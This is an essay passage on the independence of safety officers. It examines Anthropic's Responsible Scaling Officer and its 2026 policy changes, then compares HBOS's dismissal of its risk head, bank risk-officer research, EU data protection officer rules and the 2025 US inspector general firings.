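Kaplan and McCandlish also belong to a company that the seven founders set up to hold a special share. Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, this share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. If a co-founder is still the Responsible Scaling Officer then, that person will be one of the seven who together control those votes.

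The policy doesn't say who wrote it, but Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and works on its design, also has a tie to the leadership. He has said publicly that he is married to Daniela Amodei. He couldn't serve as an external reviewer because of the marriage, but nothing in the rules prevents him from drafting them. There is no sign that he or either officer has acted improperly, and it isn't surprising that a company founded by friends and relatives has them in senior jobs. The ties matter because the same small circle writes the rules, applies them and owns much of the company.

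### Why a co-founder might be a good check

Kaplan is hard to threaten because he already holds almost all of his total stake, directly or through trusts. The rest, just over 1%, is about 2.8 million options and share units. A chief executive could take away his job but not his fortune, so he is in a much safer position than the departing OpenAI staff whose shares were at risk until 2024.

Kaplan also has standing as a co-founder. Anthropic could describe a hired risk officer's resignation over a release as a disagreement with one employee, but if a co-founder resigned over one shortly before the company sold shares to the public, investors, journalists and staff would want to know why. Amodei would have to take that possibility seriously even if Kaplan never mentioned it.

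A chief science officer also knows what the models can do without waiting for an evaluator to tell him, and he would probably notice if a report left out an awkward result. In the earlier arithmetic, this makes *a*, the chance of learning about a problem, about as high as it can be for anyone.

The statistical evidence gives this argument some support. Khanna and colleagues linked fraud to a chief executive's own appointees, not to former colleagues. A co-founder with an equal stake is closer to a colleague from a previous job than to an appointee. Kaplan owes Amodei less than a protégé would, and he does not fit Weber's description of a favourite, whose position depends entirely on the chief. But someone inside Anthropic chose Kaplan for the safety post, and the other founders may have chosen him partly because they expected to agree with him.

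### Why a co-founder might be a poor one

Equal stakes make the officer hard to threaten, but also mean that the officer and the chief executive gain and lose together. If a delayed release took 1% off Anthropic's value, Kaplan would lose about $143 million on paper and Amodei about $142 million. The promise to give most of this wealth away should weaken the financial incentive but won't remove it, because people also care about how much they can give and what happens to the company they built.

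Shared beliefs may matter more than money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive, explained the theory on which the founders started Anthropic. He argued that a careful developer can reduce the danger from the whole industry by showing that safe practices are possible and pushing rivals to copy them. This works better for a company in the lead, though he admitted that being ahead also speeds everyone up. Someone who accepts the theory will think a long delay harms safety as well as losing money, because it lets less careful companies set the standard.

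The theory could be right, and an officer who agrees with it isn't being disloyal to the role. But the officer's job includes noticing when the theory no longer fits the facts, and that is difficult for someone who left OpenAI and spent nearly six years acting on it. In the experiments on auditors, private judgements shifted along with public ones, so a co-founder may be willing to confront Amodei but never see a reason to.

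Kaplan's other job adds to the problem, because as chief science officer he is responsible for much of the research whose risks he assesses. McCandlish, who was chief technology officer, was in a similar position. Mia Glaese at OpenAI is similarly in charge of both research and safety.

If bias is the main danger, protection from dismissal wouldn't help much, because a founder isn't likely to keep quiet out of fear. Outside reviewers and a well-informed Trust would help more. But this is true only while a founder has the post. The next officer could be a hired manager with an ordinary number of shares, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal at a company where the chief executive's sister chairs the board.

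### February 2026: the end of the unilateral commitment

A change to the policy tested the officer. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other contains stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

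Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it added that this situation hadn't arisen yet. Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. For instance, if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will hold the model back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In its notes on the April revision, Anthropic (2026) stressed that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

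This made the officer's personal judgement more important. By Anthropic's account, the old commitment applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Like one of Russell's filters, it kept competition out of the decision, and an officer could refuse a release by pointing to the text. Competition is now a factor in the decision. An officer who wants to stop a model for reasons the remaining promises don't cover has to persuade a chief executive who has thought about competition for years and has firm views on it.

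Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy together. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, the officer helped propose giving up the strongest rule he had. Linda Keen couldn't have done this in Canada, where changing what her role required took an act of Parliament. At Anthropic the board has to approve a change, which is a real safeguard, but the officer who is supposed to hold the company to its policy also helps rewrite it.

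No public disagreement between the officer and Amodei preceded the rewrite, so the rewrite shows only that the officer didn't prevent it. The officer may have given way to Amodei, as a critic could argue, but may also have come to think that a promise to stop unilaterally was unwise, or have argued for the change before Amodei did.

### April 2026: more power for the Trust

Two months later, version 3.2 gave the Trust the right to ask for an external review of a Risk Report, a veto over Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and regular briefings. These changes address the weaknesses of a founder-officer quite well. If the officer and the chief executive share a blind spot, trustees who don't share it can now ask for their report to be reviewed by an outsider whom they didn't choose alone.

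The Trust still can't stop an ordinary release under the policy. It can improve the evidence and put pressure on Amodei through the directors it elects. After reading the registration statement closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

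The Trust's membership has also been unsettled. Anthropic hired one of the trustees, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as its first chief global affairs officer. He left the Trust when he took the job, and The Information reported that this reduced it to three members instead of the usual five. There's nothing wrong with a trustee changing jobs, but trustees who might later want to work for Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even if they have no financial interest in the company while they serve.

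The April changes make it easier for other people to check a decision that the officer has already made with Amodei. They show very little about the officer, who may have wanted this or simply accepted it.

### November 2026: a delay announced by the chief executive

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a lot when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced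 models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

This is good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety even when no rule requires it. It also went further than outsiders had reason to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the registration statement to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

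But the chief executive favoured the delay. Amodei had called for slower AI development in September, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described his November essay as the second part of that argument. Amodei announced the decision by writing "We recently decided", and the passage doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer may have asked for the delay months before, or may have heard about it after Amodei had decided. It is similarly unclear what part OpenAI's safety committee played in that company's pause in August.

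A real test would need a case where Amodei wanted to go ahead and the officer didn't. There may have been several. If Amodei gave way, the public would see a later release or a stronger safeguard but not who had insisted on it, and if the officer gave way, the public would see an approved Risk Report. Anthropic publishes its reasoning but doesn't have to publish the officer's own opinion, so a forceful officer and a compliant one would leave almost the same record. Asking the officer to sign a separate statement, and to explain any disagreement to the Trust, would make it easier to tell them apart.

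## HBOS in 2004 and the legal protection of risk and compliance officers

After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union gave banks' heads of risk a protection from dismissal that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer lacks. One of the best-documented earlier dismissals of a risk head took place at HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland. In 2004 its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk, who had criticised the bank's sales culture. An executive from the sales side then took charge of risk. Four years later HBOS needed emergency loans from the Bank of England, and Lloyds TSB took it over in January 2009.

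### What Moore told the bank

Moore was a barrister and a former partner at the accountancy firm KPMG, with no known personal tie to Crosby. His job was to check that HBOS followed the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. He reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis.

The FSA was already worried about HBOS. In January 2004 an FSA director told Crosby that the bank's controls were inadequate and behind the industry's, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the two bodies that later replaced the FSA. The FSA also made HBOS hold more capital and commissioned an outside review of its risk management.

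Moore gave his side in a February 2009 memorandum to a parliamentary committee, reprinted by van Deventer (2009) in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure*. His team investigated the sales culture at Halifax, the retail arm, and concluded that it had got out of control. Someone left the full report out of the papers for the board's audit committee, so he circulated it himself. Ellis reprimanded him, but the audit committee's chairman thanked him and said he now understood how serious the problems were.

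Moore says he also told the board to consider how much sales growth was possible "without putting customers and colleagues at risk". The company secretary didn't minute the remark, and Ellis told Moore in writing that minutes weren't a verbatim record. When Moore suggested to the audit committee that someone in his job needed a direct line to the non-executive directors, in case he had to criticise executives, Ellis reprimanded him again.

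Moore also described a personal tie between Andy Hornby, who ran the retail division, and Charles Dunstone, the founder of a mobile phone retailer, who chaired the committee that oversaw the division's risks. According to Moore, Dunstone admitted that he was very friendly with Hornby and had no real idea how to chair the committee. This is Moore's recollection alone. If it is accurate, Dunstone was only formally independent, like many of the directors in Hwang and Kim's study.

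### The dismissal and the bank's side

In October 2004 HBOS decided to create a more senior post, group risk director, and give it to Jo Dawson, who had a background in sales. Ellis told the FSA in confidence on 25 October that Moore would report to Dawson. The plan then changed, and Moore learned on 8 November that he was losing his job.

Crosby later told the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the bank's failure, that a restructuring had made Moore's role redundant. He denied removing Moore for challenging the bank. Moore told the Sunday Herald that the role couldn't be redundant because regulation required the bank to have someone in it. He also quoted a memo in which Crosby wrote, "The decision is mine and mine alone." Moore's argument about redundancy is stronger, since HBOS asked the FSA to approve Dawson for the same compliance duty that Moore had held.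 But a bank can keep a duty and reorganise the jobs around it, so the restructuring could still have made Moore's job redundant.

Moore took his allegations to the FSA in December. The FSA postponed Dawson's approval while HBOS had an outside firm investigate. HBOS chose KPMG, its own auditor and Moore's former employer. KPMG spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people and reported in April 2005. It credited Moore with strengthening his team, but found that his deteriorating relationships with colleagues were a key factor in his dismissal. It saw no evidence that HBOS had dismissed him for "performing his job too well", and it considered Dawson fit for her post.

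KPMG had some reason to reach this conclusion. The non-executive directors were so critical of Moore that KPMG told the FSA the case against him was largely incontestable. Crosby formally complained that the investigators had interviewed too many people and been hostile, so he at least didn't think they were on his side. Moore also admitted that he hadn't objected to KPMG at the start.

The FCA and PRA, however, judged that using the bank's auditor, KPMG, for the investigation was inappropriate even by the standards of the time. Moore says that KPMG didn't interview key witnesses. He also quotes Tony Hobson, the non-executive director who chaired the audit committee, warmly praising Moore's team three weeks after Moore learned of his dismissal. It isn't clear whether Hobson was among the directors who criticised Moore to KPMG.

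KPMG's finding and Moore's complaint could both be true. Moore's job was to tell powerful colleagues that they were breaking rules, and he thought this would inevitably upset some of them. An employer can therefore almost always point to bad relationships when it dismisses such an officer. An investigator would have to work out whether the officer's manner or the message had damaged the relationships, and the people best placed to answer are the ones the officer criticised.

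HBOS settled Moore's claim in mid-2005 for what he called substantial damages, and he agreed to keep quiet. British law already protected whistleblowers, and it got him money, but he didn't get his job back and the public wasn't warned. He broke the agreement in February 2009. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from the regulator on the day the Financial Times published the memorandum. Moore wondered whether Crosby's seat on the FSA's board had made the regulator reluctant to act in 2004, but the FCA and PRA found no evidence that Crosby had unduly influenced the FSA's supervision of HBOS.

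### What became of the post

The FSA had doubts about Dawson because she would be overseeing the advisory sales business she had just left. Crosby replied that she had every incentive to succeed, since she could use the job "as a launch pad for a more senior role". That is an odd incentive for a safety post, because the officer's next job depends on the executives she is checking.

Dawson stayed for about a year. Her successor, Dan Watkins, stayed for 18 months, and a third director followed him, so three people with no background in risk held the post within three years. Angela Smith, another senior risk specialist who had been a candidate for the job, left in late 2005. Dawson said she had a strong team, and KPMG had argued that a risk director doesn't need technical expertise if specialists provide it. That argument weakened as the specialists left. Dawson also told the Commission that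 the risk function had influence but no veto.

The Commission concluded in its 2013 report, as quoted in Bright Law's *Case study*, that successive risk directors were "fatally weakened". It blamed their inexperience, the power of the divisions, and the directors' knowledge that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) reports the Commission's verdict that the weaknesses of group risk were "a matter of design, not accident". The Commission held Crosby, Hornby and the chairman, Lord Stevenson, responsible.

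Hobby (2013), in *An Accident Waiting to Happen*, took the Commission's report as confirmation of Moore's allegations. That is right about the weakness of the risk function and the bank's appetite for growth. It is less clear that listening to Moore would have saved the bank, because most of the losses came from divisions he hadn't clashed with. The FCA and PRA give these figures for loans and securities that lost value between 2008 and 2011:

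| Division | Loans and securities | Losses | Losses as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | £258 billion | £6.6 billion | 3% |
| Corporate | £123 billion | £21.9 billion | 18% |
| International | £62 billion | £15.5 billion | 25% |
| Treasury | £79 billion | £6.9 billion | 9% |

The regulators thought it unlikely that the retail losses alone would have threatened the bank's solvency. Moore had told the FSA in 2004 that he had good relations with every division except Retail. In his 2009 memorandum he says he warned that HBOS was a serious risk to financial stability, but the sentence he wanted included in the 2004 minutes is about customers and colleagues. He was responsible for regulatory compliance, while other staff judged the quality of corporate loans.

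His dismissal probably weakened the post more than it affected any particular decision. After he and Smith left, the people who might have questioned corporate lending were less experienced and had more to lose by objecting. One of the later risk directors admitted that his function challenged Retail much more effectively than it challenged Corporate.

### A duty to report: the McDonald's ruling

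Moore said that HBOS punished him for speaking up. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders of McDonald's sued an officer for not speaking up. The officer, David Fairhurst, was global head of human resources, so he was responsible for dealing with sexual harassment. According to the complaint, he and Steve Easterbrook had become close friends in the London office, and Easterbrook promoted him soon after becoming chief executive in 2015.

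The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) sets out the shareholders' allegations. Human resources staff ignored complaints, and employees feared retaliation. In 2016 and 2018, restaurant workers filed coordinated complaints with a federal agency and staged walkouts. At a staff party in November 2018, Fairhurst pulled an employee onto his lap in front of more than 30 people. The company had a zero-tolerance policy, but Easterbrook proposed that Fairhurst keep his job and lose half of that year's target bonus, and the board's audit committee agreed. McDonald's dismissed Fairhurst a year later after another incident.

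In January 2023 the judge, Travis Laster, ruled that officers have a legal duty of oversight, rejecting Fairhurst's argument that only directors do. Officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring them the information they need, and must report warning signs upwards. The duty normally covers only an officer's own area, but a particularly serious sign may oblige them to report something outside it. Officers are liable only if they act in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring warning signs, and not for carelessness alone.

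Laster was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he had to assume the complaint was true, and the friendship remains an allegation. On 1 March he dismissed the whole suit, including the claims against Fairhurst, because a company's board normally decides whether to sue on its behalf and the shareholders hadn't shown good enough reason to bypass it. Simpson Thacher (2023), a law firm, noted that the dismissal raised questions about how much weight the January ruling would carry as precedent. Later that year, in a case about the scooter maker Segway, another judge of the same court accepted that officers have this duty, but dismissed the claim and stressed how hard such claims are to win.

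The ruling still matters for safety officers with personal ties to a leader, because it makes reporting a legal duty that friendship doesn't excuse them from. In practice, though, it is mostly boards that enforce this duty. The McDonald's audit committee knew about the incident in 2018 and accepted the chief executive's lenient proposal for his alleged friend.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

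HBOS is a single case, and its weak risk function may have been a symptom of its strategy. The financial crisis let researchers compare many banks under the same sudden pressure.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) compared US banks by whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. They measured performance by share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, which in that period mostly meant losing less. The usual measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, had either no significant link to performance or a negative one.

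Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) measured status in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. It covers whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. It also includes a measure of relative pay:

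Centrality = chief risk officer's total pay ÷ chief executive's total pay

A risk officer paid $2 million under a chief executive paid $10 million would score 0.2. Pay is a crude measure of status, but executives notice it.

An early version of the study covered the 74 largest listed bank holding companies. Those with a higher index in 2006, before the crisis, had fewer risky mortgage securities, a smaller share of bad loans and less extreme share-price losses in 2007 and 2008. In the published version, which covers 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

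Both studies have the same selection problem as the research on boards, since a cautious bank may both hire a senior risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. Measuring the index before the crisis rules out that banks strengthened risk management because of their losses, but the selection problem remains. The HBOS case is consistent with either selection or an effect of risk management itself, because the same leaders chose both the growth strategy and the junior status of the risk function.

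In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks which appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, riskier derivatives. They suggest that the officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk. This doesn't contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how much standing the officer had, not just whether a bank had one. But a weak risk officer may be worse than none if other staff become less careful.

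### Rules on removing a head of risk

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires banks to have a risk function that is independent of the business lines and has enough authority, resources and access to the board. The head of risk must be able to take concerns directly to the directors who oversee management, and the bank can't remove the head of risk without those directors' prior approval. A 2024 revision extended this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

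The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, goes further in its 2015 principles on corporate governance. It recommends that:

- the board or its risk committee should approve the risk officer's appointment, dismissal and pay
- the bank should announce publicly that a risk officer has been removed, and discuss the reasons with its supervisor
- the risk officer shouldn't also run a business line or serve as, for example, finance director

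These principles aren't law, though supervisors refer to them when they assess banks. US rules give risk officers less protection from dismissal, but they require the risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Since 2016 large British banks have also had to make a named non-executive director responsible for protecting the risk function's independence, so the regulator knows whom to ask if something goes wrong.

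Moore made similar proposals in 2009. Before a bank dismissed anyone in charge of a key control function, he wanted the non-executive directors to hold a full, minuted meeting, the officer to have a right of reply, and the regulator to give formal approval. The EU rule requires only the directors' approval.

At HBOS, requiring the non-executive directors' consent probably wouldn't have saved Moore's job on its own. They were outspokenly critical of him by early 2005, and Crosby would presumably have obtained their consent. Directors' consent also gives less protection where the board is co-opted. A right of reply would have helped Moore more, because he could have shown the directors his report on the sales culture as the possible reason for his dismissal. An obligation to discuss the reasons with the FSA would have forced Crosby to explain the dismissal before it happened.

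### Data protection officers

Data protection officers have the strongest protection against dismissal in EU law, though few people think of their post as a safety function. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, public bodies and many companies must appoint one to check how they handle personal information. Employers may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

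The ban covers only dismissals because of the officer's work, so an employer can still dismiss the officer for another reason. Many employers will say they had another reason, as HBOS did. Germany deals with this by allowing dismissal only for just cause, a standard that normally applies to serious misconduct. This protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post.

In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether national law may protect data protection officers from dismissal more strictly than the GDPR does. A German company had dismissed its data protection officer, who also led its legal team, saying that it was outsourcing the work. The German courts held the dismissal invalid because restructuring wasn't a just cause. The Court of Justice ruled that countries may give officers this extra protection, even against dismissals unrelated to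 their duties. But national law can't force an employer to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or isn't doing the job properly.

The second major case, *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), was about conflicts of interest. The officer also chaired the company's works council, which represents employees, and the company removed him after a state data protection authority objected to his holding both roles. The court ruled that an officer has a conflict if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. Germany's federal labour court then found that chairing the works council involved such decisions and upheld his removal. Under this test, officers can't check decisions they also make, a standard that a chief scientist with a safety post at an AI company would find hard to meet.

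The two rulings show that protection from removal should be paired with rules on conflicts of interest. A just-cause rule alone can protect someone who should never have had the job. The X-FAB test lets the employer remove an officer who has a conflict of interest without having to argue about the officer's personality.

### Reporting to the general counsel

Compliance officers check whether a company follows the law, so many companies have put them under the general counsel, the chief lawyer. People have argued about this arrangement for over twenty years, mostly in American health care.

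The case against combining the two jobs is that they conflict. A general counsel defends the company, which can mean keeping a problem confidential and arguing that nothing illegal happened. A compliance officer is supposed to find the problem and make sure the company fixes it, and sometimes discloses it. In 2003 Senator Charles Grassley criticised Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company, for giving both posts to one person, saying it didn't take a pig farmer from Iowa to smell the conflict. The office of the inspector general of the US health department has long opposed the arrangement too. Its 2023 guidance says that a compliance officer should report to the chief executive or the board, and shouldn't lead the legal department or report to it.

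Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argued in 2010 against separating compliance from the legal department, because most compliance questions are legal questions and a separate department may duplicate the lawyers' work or compete with them. Chief executives usually listen to their general counsel, but a compliance officer in a separate, junior post may be ignored. Legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice confidential, can also make employees more willing to describe what went wrong.

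Both sides assume that the aim is to get bad news to someone who will act on it. They disagree over whether the compliance officer's own standing or the general counsel's does this better. Moore's case gives some support to the critics, because his reports went through a senior executive whose colleagues he was criticising. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that he told the Commission there was a conflict of interest in passing risk concerns to executives responsible for growth. But moving him from the finance director to the chief executive, as the health inspector general's guidance would allow, would have put him directly under the man who dismissed him.

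US sentencing guidelines offer a compromise. A company convicted of a crime can get a lower fine for having a good compliance programme. Since 2010 it can keep that reduction even if a senior manager took part in the crime, provided among other things that the head of compliance has a direct reporting obligation to the board. The officer can still work for the general counsel from day to day, as long as the general counsel can't block the officer's access to the board.

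### How well the protections work

There is much less evidence about protection from dismissal than about rank and reporting lines. The studies of the crisis cover years before the EU directive, and they don't test what happens when a chief executive needs permission to dismiss a risk officer. Successful protection is also hard to observe, because if a chief executive decides against dismissing an officer, expecting the board to refuse, nobody outside the bank is likely to hear about it.

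Banks can also get around the rules. HBOS told the FSA that it and Moore had agreed on his departure, and a bank that pays an officer to resign may never have to ask its directors to approve a removal. Basel's advice to announce removals and explain them to supervisors would cover more of these cases, if supervisors treat a paid resignation as a removal.

A leader or board can also leave the post empty. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while its losses on bonds were growing. US rules already required the risk officer to report to the board's risk committee, but nobody held the post during those months.

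Data protection officers are the best-surveyed group. In 2023, authorities across Europe questioned them and their employers and received more than 17,000 replies, which the European Data Protection Board summarised in January 2024. Most officers said that they had clear tasks, received no instructions on how to carry them out and usually had their advice followed. A minority lacked resources or didn't report to top management. These answers are encouraging, but the survey would mostly have missed officers who had lost their posts, and some officers may have reported good conditions because they had never had to oppose anything important.

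Data protection authorities have mainly punished organisations for giving their data protection officers conflicting roles. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit. In 2022 the Berlin authority fined a subsidiary of an online retail group €525,000 because its officer was supervising decisions he had made in another role. A regulator can establish such a conflict from an organisation chart, but proving that an employer dismissed someone for doing the job well is much harder, as Moore found.

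## United States inspectors general and the dismissals of 2025

Moore couldn't prove that HBOS had dismissed him for his criticism, because an employer can nearly always offer another reason. US law addresses this problem for inspectors general, who look for waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies. The president must explain a dismissal to Congress before it takes effect. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed most of the inspectors general at the largest departments without notifying Congress. A judge refused to reinstate eight of the inspectors general, despite finding that Trump had broken the law.

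### What the law asks of an inspector general

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after the Watergate scandal and President Richard Nixon's resignation. A. Sprightley Ryan, a former inspector general of the Smithsonian Institution, compared the job to "an internal cop and an internal auditor" in ABC News' *Inspector general vacancies after Trump firings draw questions*. Auditors examine whether a programme works and obeys the law, and investigators look into people suspected of misconduct.

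More than 70 agencies have an inspector general, and the president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's consent, according to Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues (2025) in *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. Inspectors general usually report on money, but they have also covered graver matters, such as the CIA's detention and interrogation of prisoners.

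Congress strengthened the Act in 2008 and 2022, and its main rules are now these:

- The president must choose inspectors general without regard to party and "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability".
- The head of the agency has general supervision over the inspector general, but can't stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. A few heads, such as the secretaries of defense and homeland security, can do so on sensitive matters such as intelligence, and must then explain themselves to Congress.
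- Every six months the inspector general reports to the agency head, who has 30 days to pass the report to Congress and may not edit it. For an especially serious problem the deadline is seven days.
- The president can remove an inspector general but must tell Congress why. Since 2008 the explanation has been due 30 days in advance, and since 2022 it has had to include "detailed and case-specific reasons".
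- Since 2022, the inspector general's deputy normally takes over a vacant post. If the president prefers someone else, it has to be a senior employee of an inspector general's office who was already there 90 days before the vacancy.

The rule on removing inspectors general is weaker than the EU's rule on removing a bank's head of risk, because the president needs nobody's approval. The president must give detailed reasons, but they don't have to be good ones. Congress added the requirement for detail after Trump removed inspectors general in his first term and offered little more than a "loss of confidence" in them, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*.

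Inspectors general also relied on a custom that new presidents left them in place. Ronald Reagan, the exception, dismissed all the presidentially appointed ones on his first day in 1981. He drew criticism from both parties and reappointed five of them two months later.

### Charles Edwards at Homeland Security

The Act helps more when an inspector general wants to be independent than when they would rather please the department. Charles Edwards, the deputy inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, became acting head of the office in 2011 and ran it for almost three years. He wanted the president to nominate him for the permanent post.

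In April 2014 a Senate subcommittee led by the Democrat Claire McCaskill and the Republican Ron Johnson reported on its investigation of Edwards. It found that he had socialised with senior officials of the department over drinks and dinner, told them about the timing and findings of his office's work, and delayed or altered reports to suit them. It also found that he had sought legal advice from the department's lawyers, although his office had its own counsel, and had not recused himself from some work that posed a conflict of interest because his wife worked in the department.

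The secretary could stop an audit only if it involved sensitive matters such as intelligence or counterterrorism, but the department's leaders didn't need wider power when a friend held the post. Ambition probably mattered too. Like Jo Dawson at HBOS, Edwards had reason to think about his next job while checking people who could help him get it. A rule that barred acting inspectors general from the permanent post would have removed that incentive but not affected the friendships.

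Whistleblowers in Edwards's office brought the complaints to Congress. He moved to another job in the department in December 2013, days before he was due to testify, and the secretary, Jeh Johnson, put him on leave once the report came out. The Act's reporting rules hadn't exposed him because he decided what went into the reports.

### The emails of 24 January 2025

On the evening of 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House personnel office sent the inspectors general identical two-sentence emails. The emails dismissed each of them "effective immediately" and cited "changing priorities", as quoted in CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. The agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Of the Cabinet departments' inspectors general, only those at Justice and Homeland Security kept their jobs.

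Most news reports give the number dismissed as 17. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, counted 18, as did Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) in a law review article that called the dismissals an "existential threat" to the offices. A report by Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, counted 19. Dorgelo and colleagues counted 15 Senate-confirmed inspectors general that night and 17 by late October. The counts probably differ because only some include later dismissals or posts that don't need Senate confirmation.

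The White House called the dismissed inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system" against their political enemies. Dorgelo and colleagues, whose think tank is critical of the administration, believe Trump was retaliating or trying to prevent unwelcome investigations. They point out that he kept Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security, although a panel of fellow inspectors general had found in 2024 that Cuffari had abused his authority.

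Retaliation is a good explanation for the later dismissal of Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development. He lost his job in February, a day after his office reported that the administration's cuts had left oversight of humanitarian aid "largely non-operational". Retaliation explains the January emails less well, because dismissing nearly everyone at once looks more like a rejection of the custom that inspectors general stay on when the president changes. Either motive may have had much the same effect on their successors.

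Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, said there might be good reasons for the dismissals. He also said that Congress hadn't received the notice "that the law demands", according to PBS News' *Trump fires more than a dozen independent inspectors general at government agencies*. He and the committee's senior Democrat asked Trump for the reasons but had received no reply by September.

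### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the dismissed officials sued on 12 February 2025, seeking reinstatement and back pay. They were Robert Storch of the Department of Defense, for whom the case is named, and the inspectors general of the Departments of State, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Education and Labor and of the Small Business Administration.

The government argued that the president didn't have to wait 30 days because Congress had put the power to remove and the duty to notify in separate sentences "with no grammatical connection between them". Associated Press' *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports this argument and the 24 September ruling by Judge Ana Reyes, whom President Joe Biden had appointed. Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that "President Trump violated the IGA", the Inspector General Act.

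Reyes nevertheless refused to reinstate the inspectors general. Courts normally order this kind of remedy only for irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't later compensate for, and she held that losing 30 days in the post didn't qualify. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress a proper notice and remove them a month later. At a hearing in March, she had also said he might put them on leave for that month. She wrote that they "deserved better from their government" and left back pay to be decided later.

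The notice rule therefore can't keep an inspector general in office if the president is willing to break it. A judge might still award compensation for the missed month's notice, but the amount may be small, and the government would pay it rather than the person who broke the law. A rule like this works mainly by making a dismissal embarrassing, which it can do only if Congress objects loudly enough, as both parties did in 1981.

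Reyes then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a dispute about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court ruled in June 2026, and on 20 July Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth*. The claim for back pay and the constitutional question were still open then, a year and a half after the emails.

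### Whether a president must be free to dismiss them

Trump dismissed Eric Soskin, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, on the same night as the others. Soskin thought Trump had the right to dismiss him, and argued for the government's side in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025).

Soskin's argument starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. Presidents can't do that alone, so they rely on officers. He argues that voters can hold a president responsible for what those officers do only if the president can remove them, because otherwise, in a phrase he takes from the Supreme Court, "the buck would stop somewhere else".

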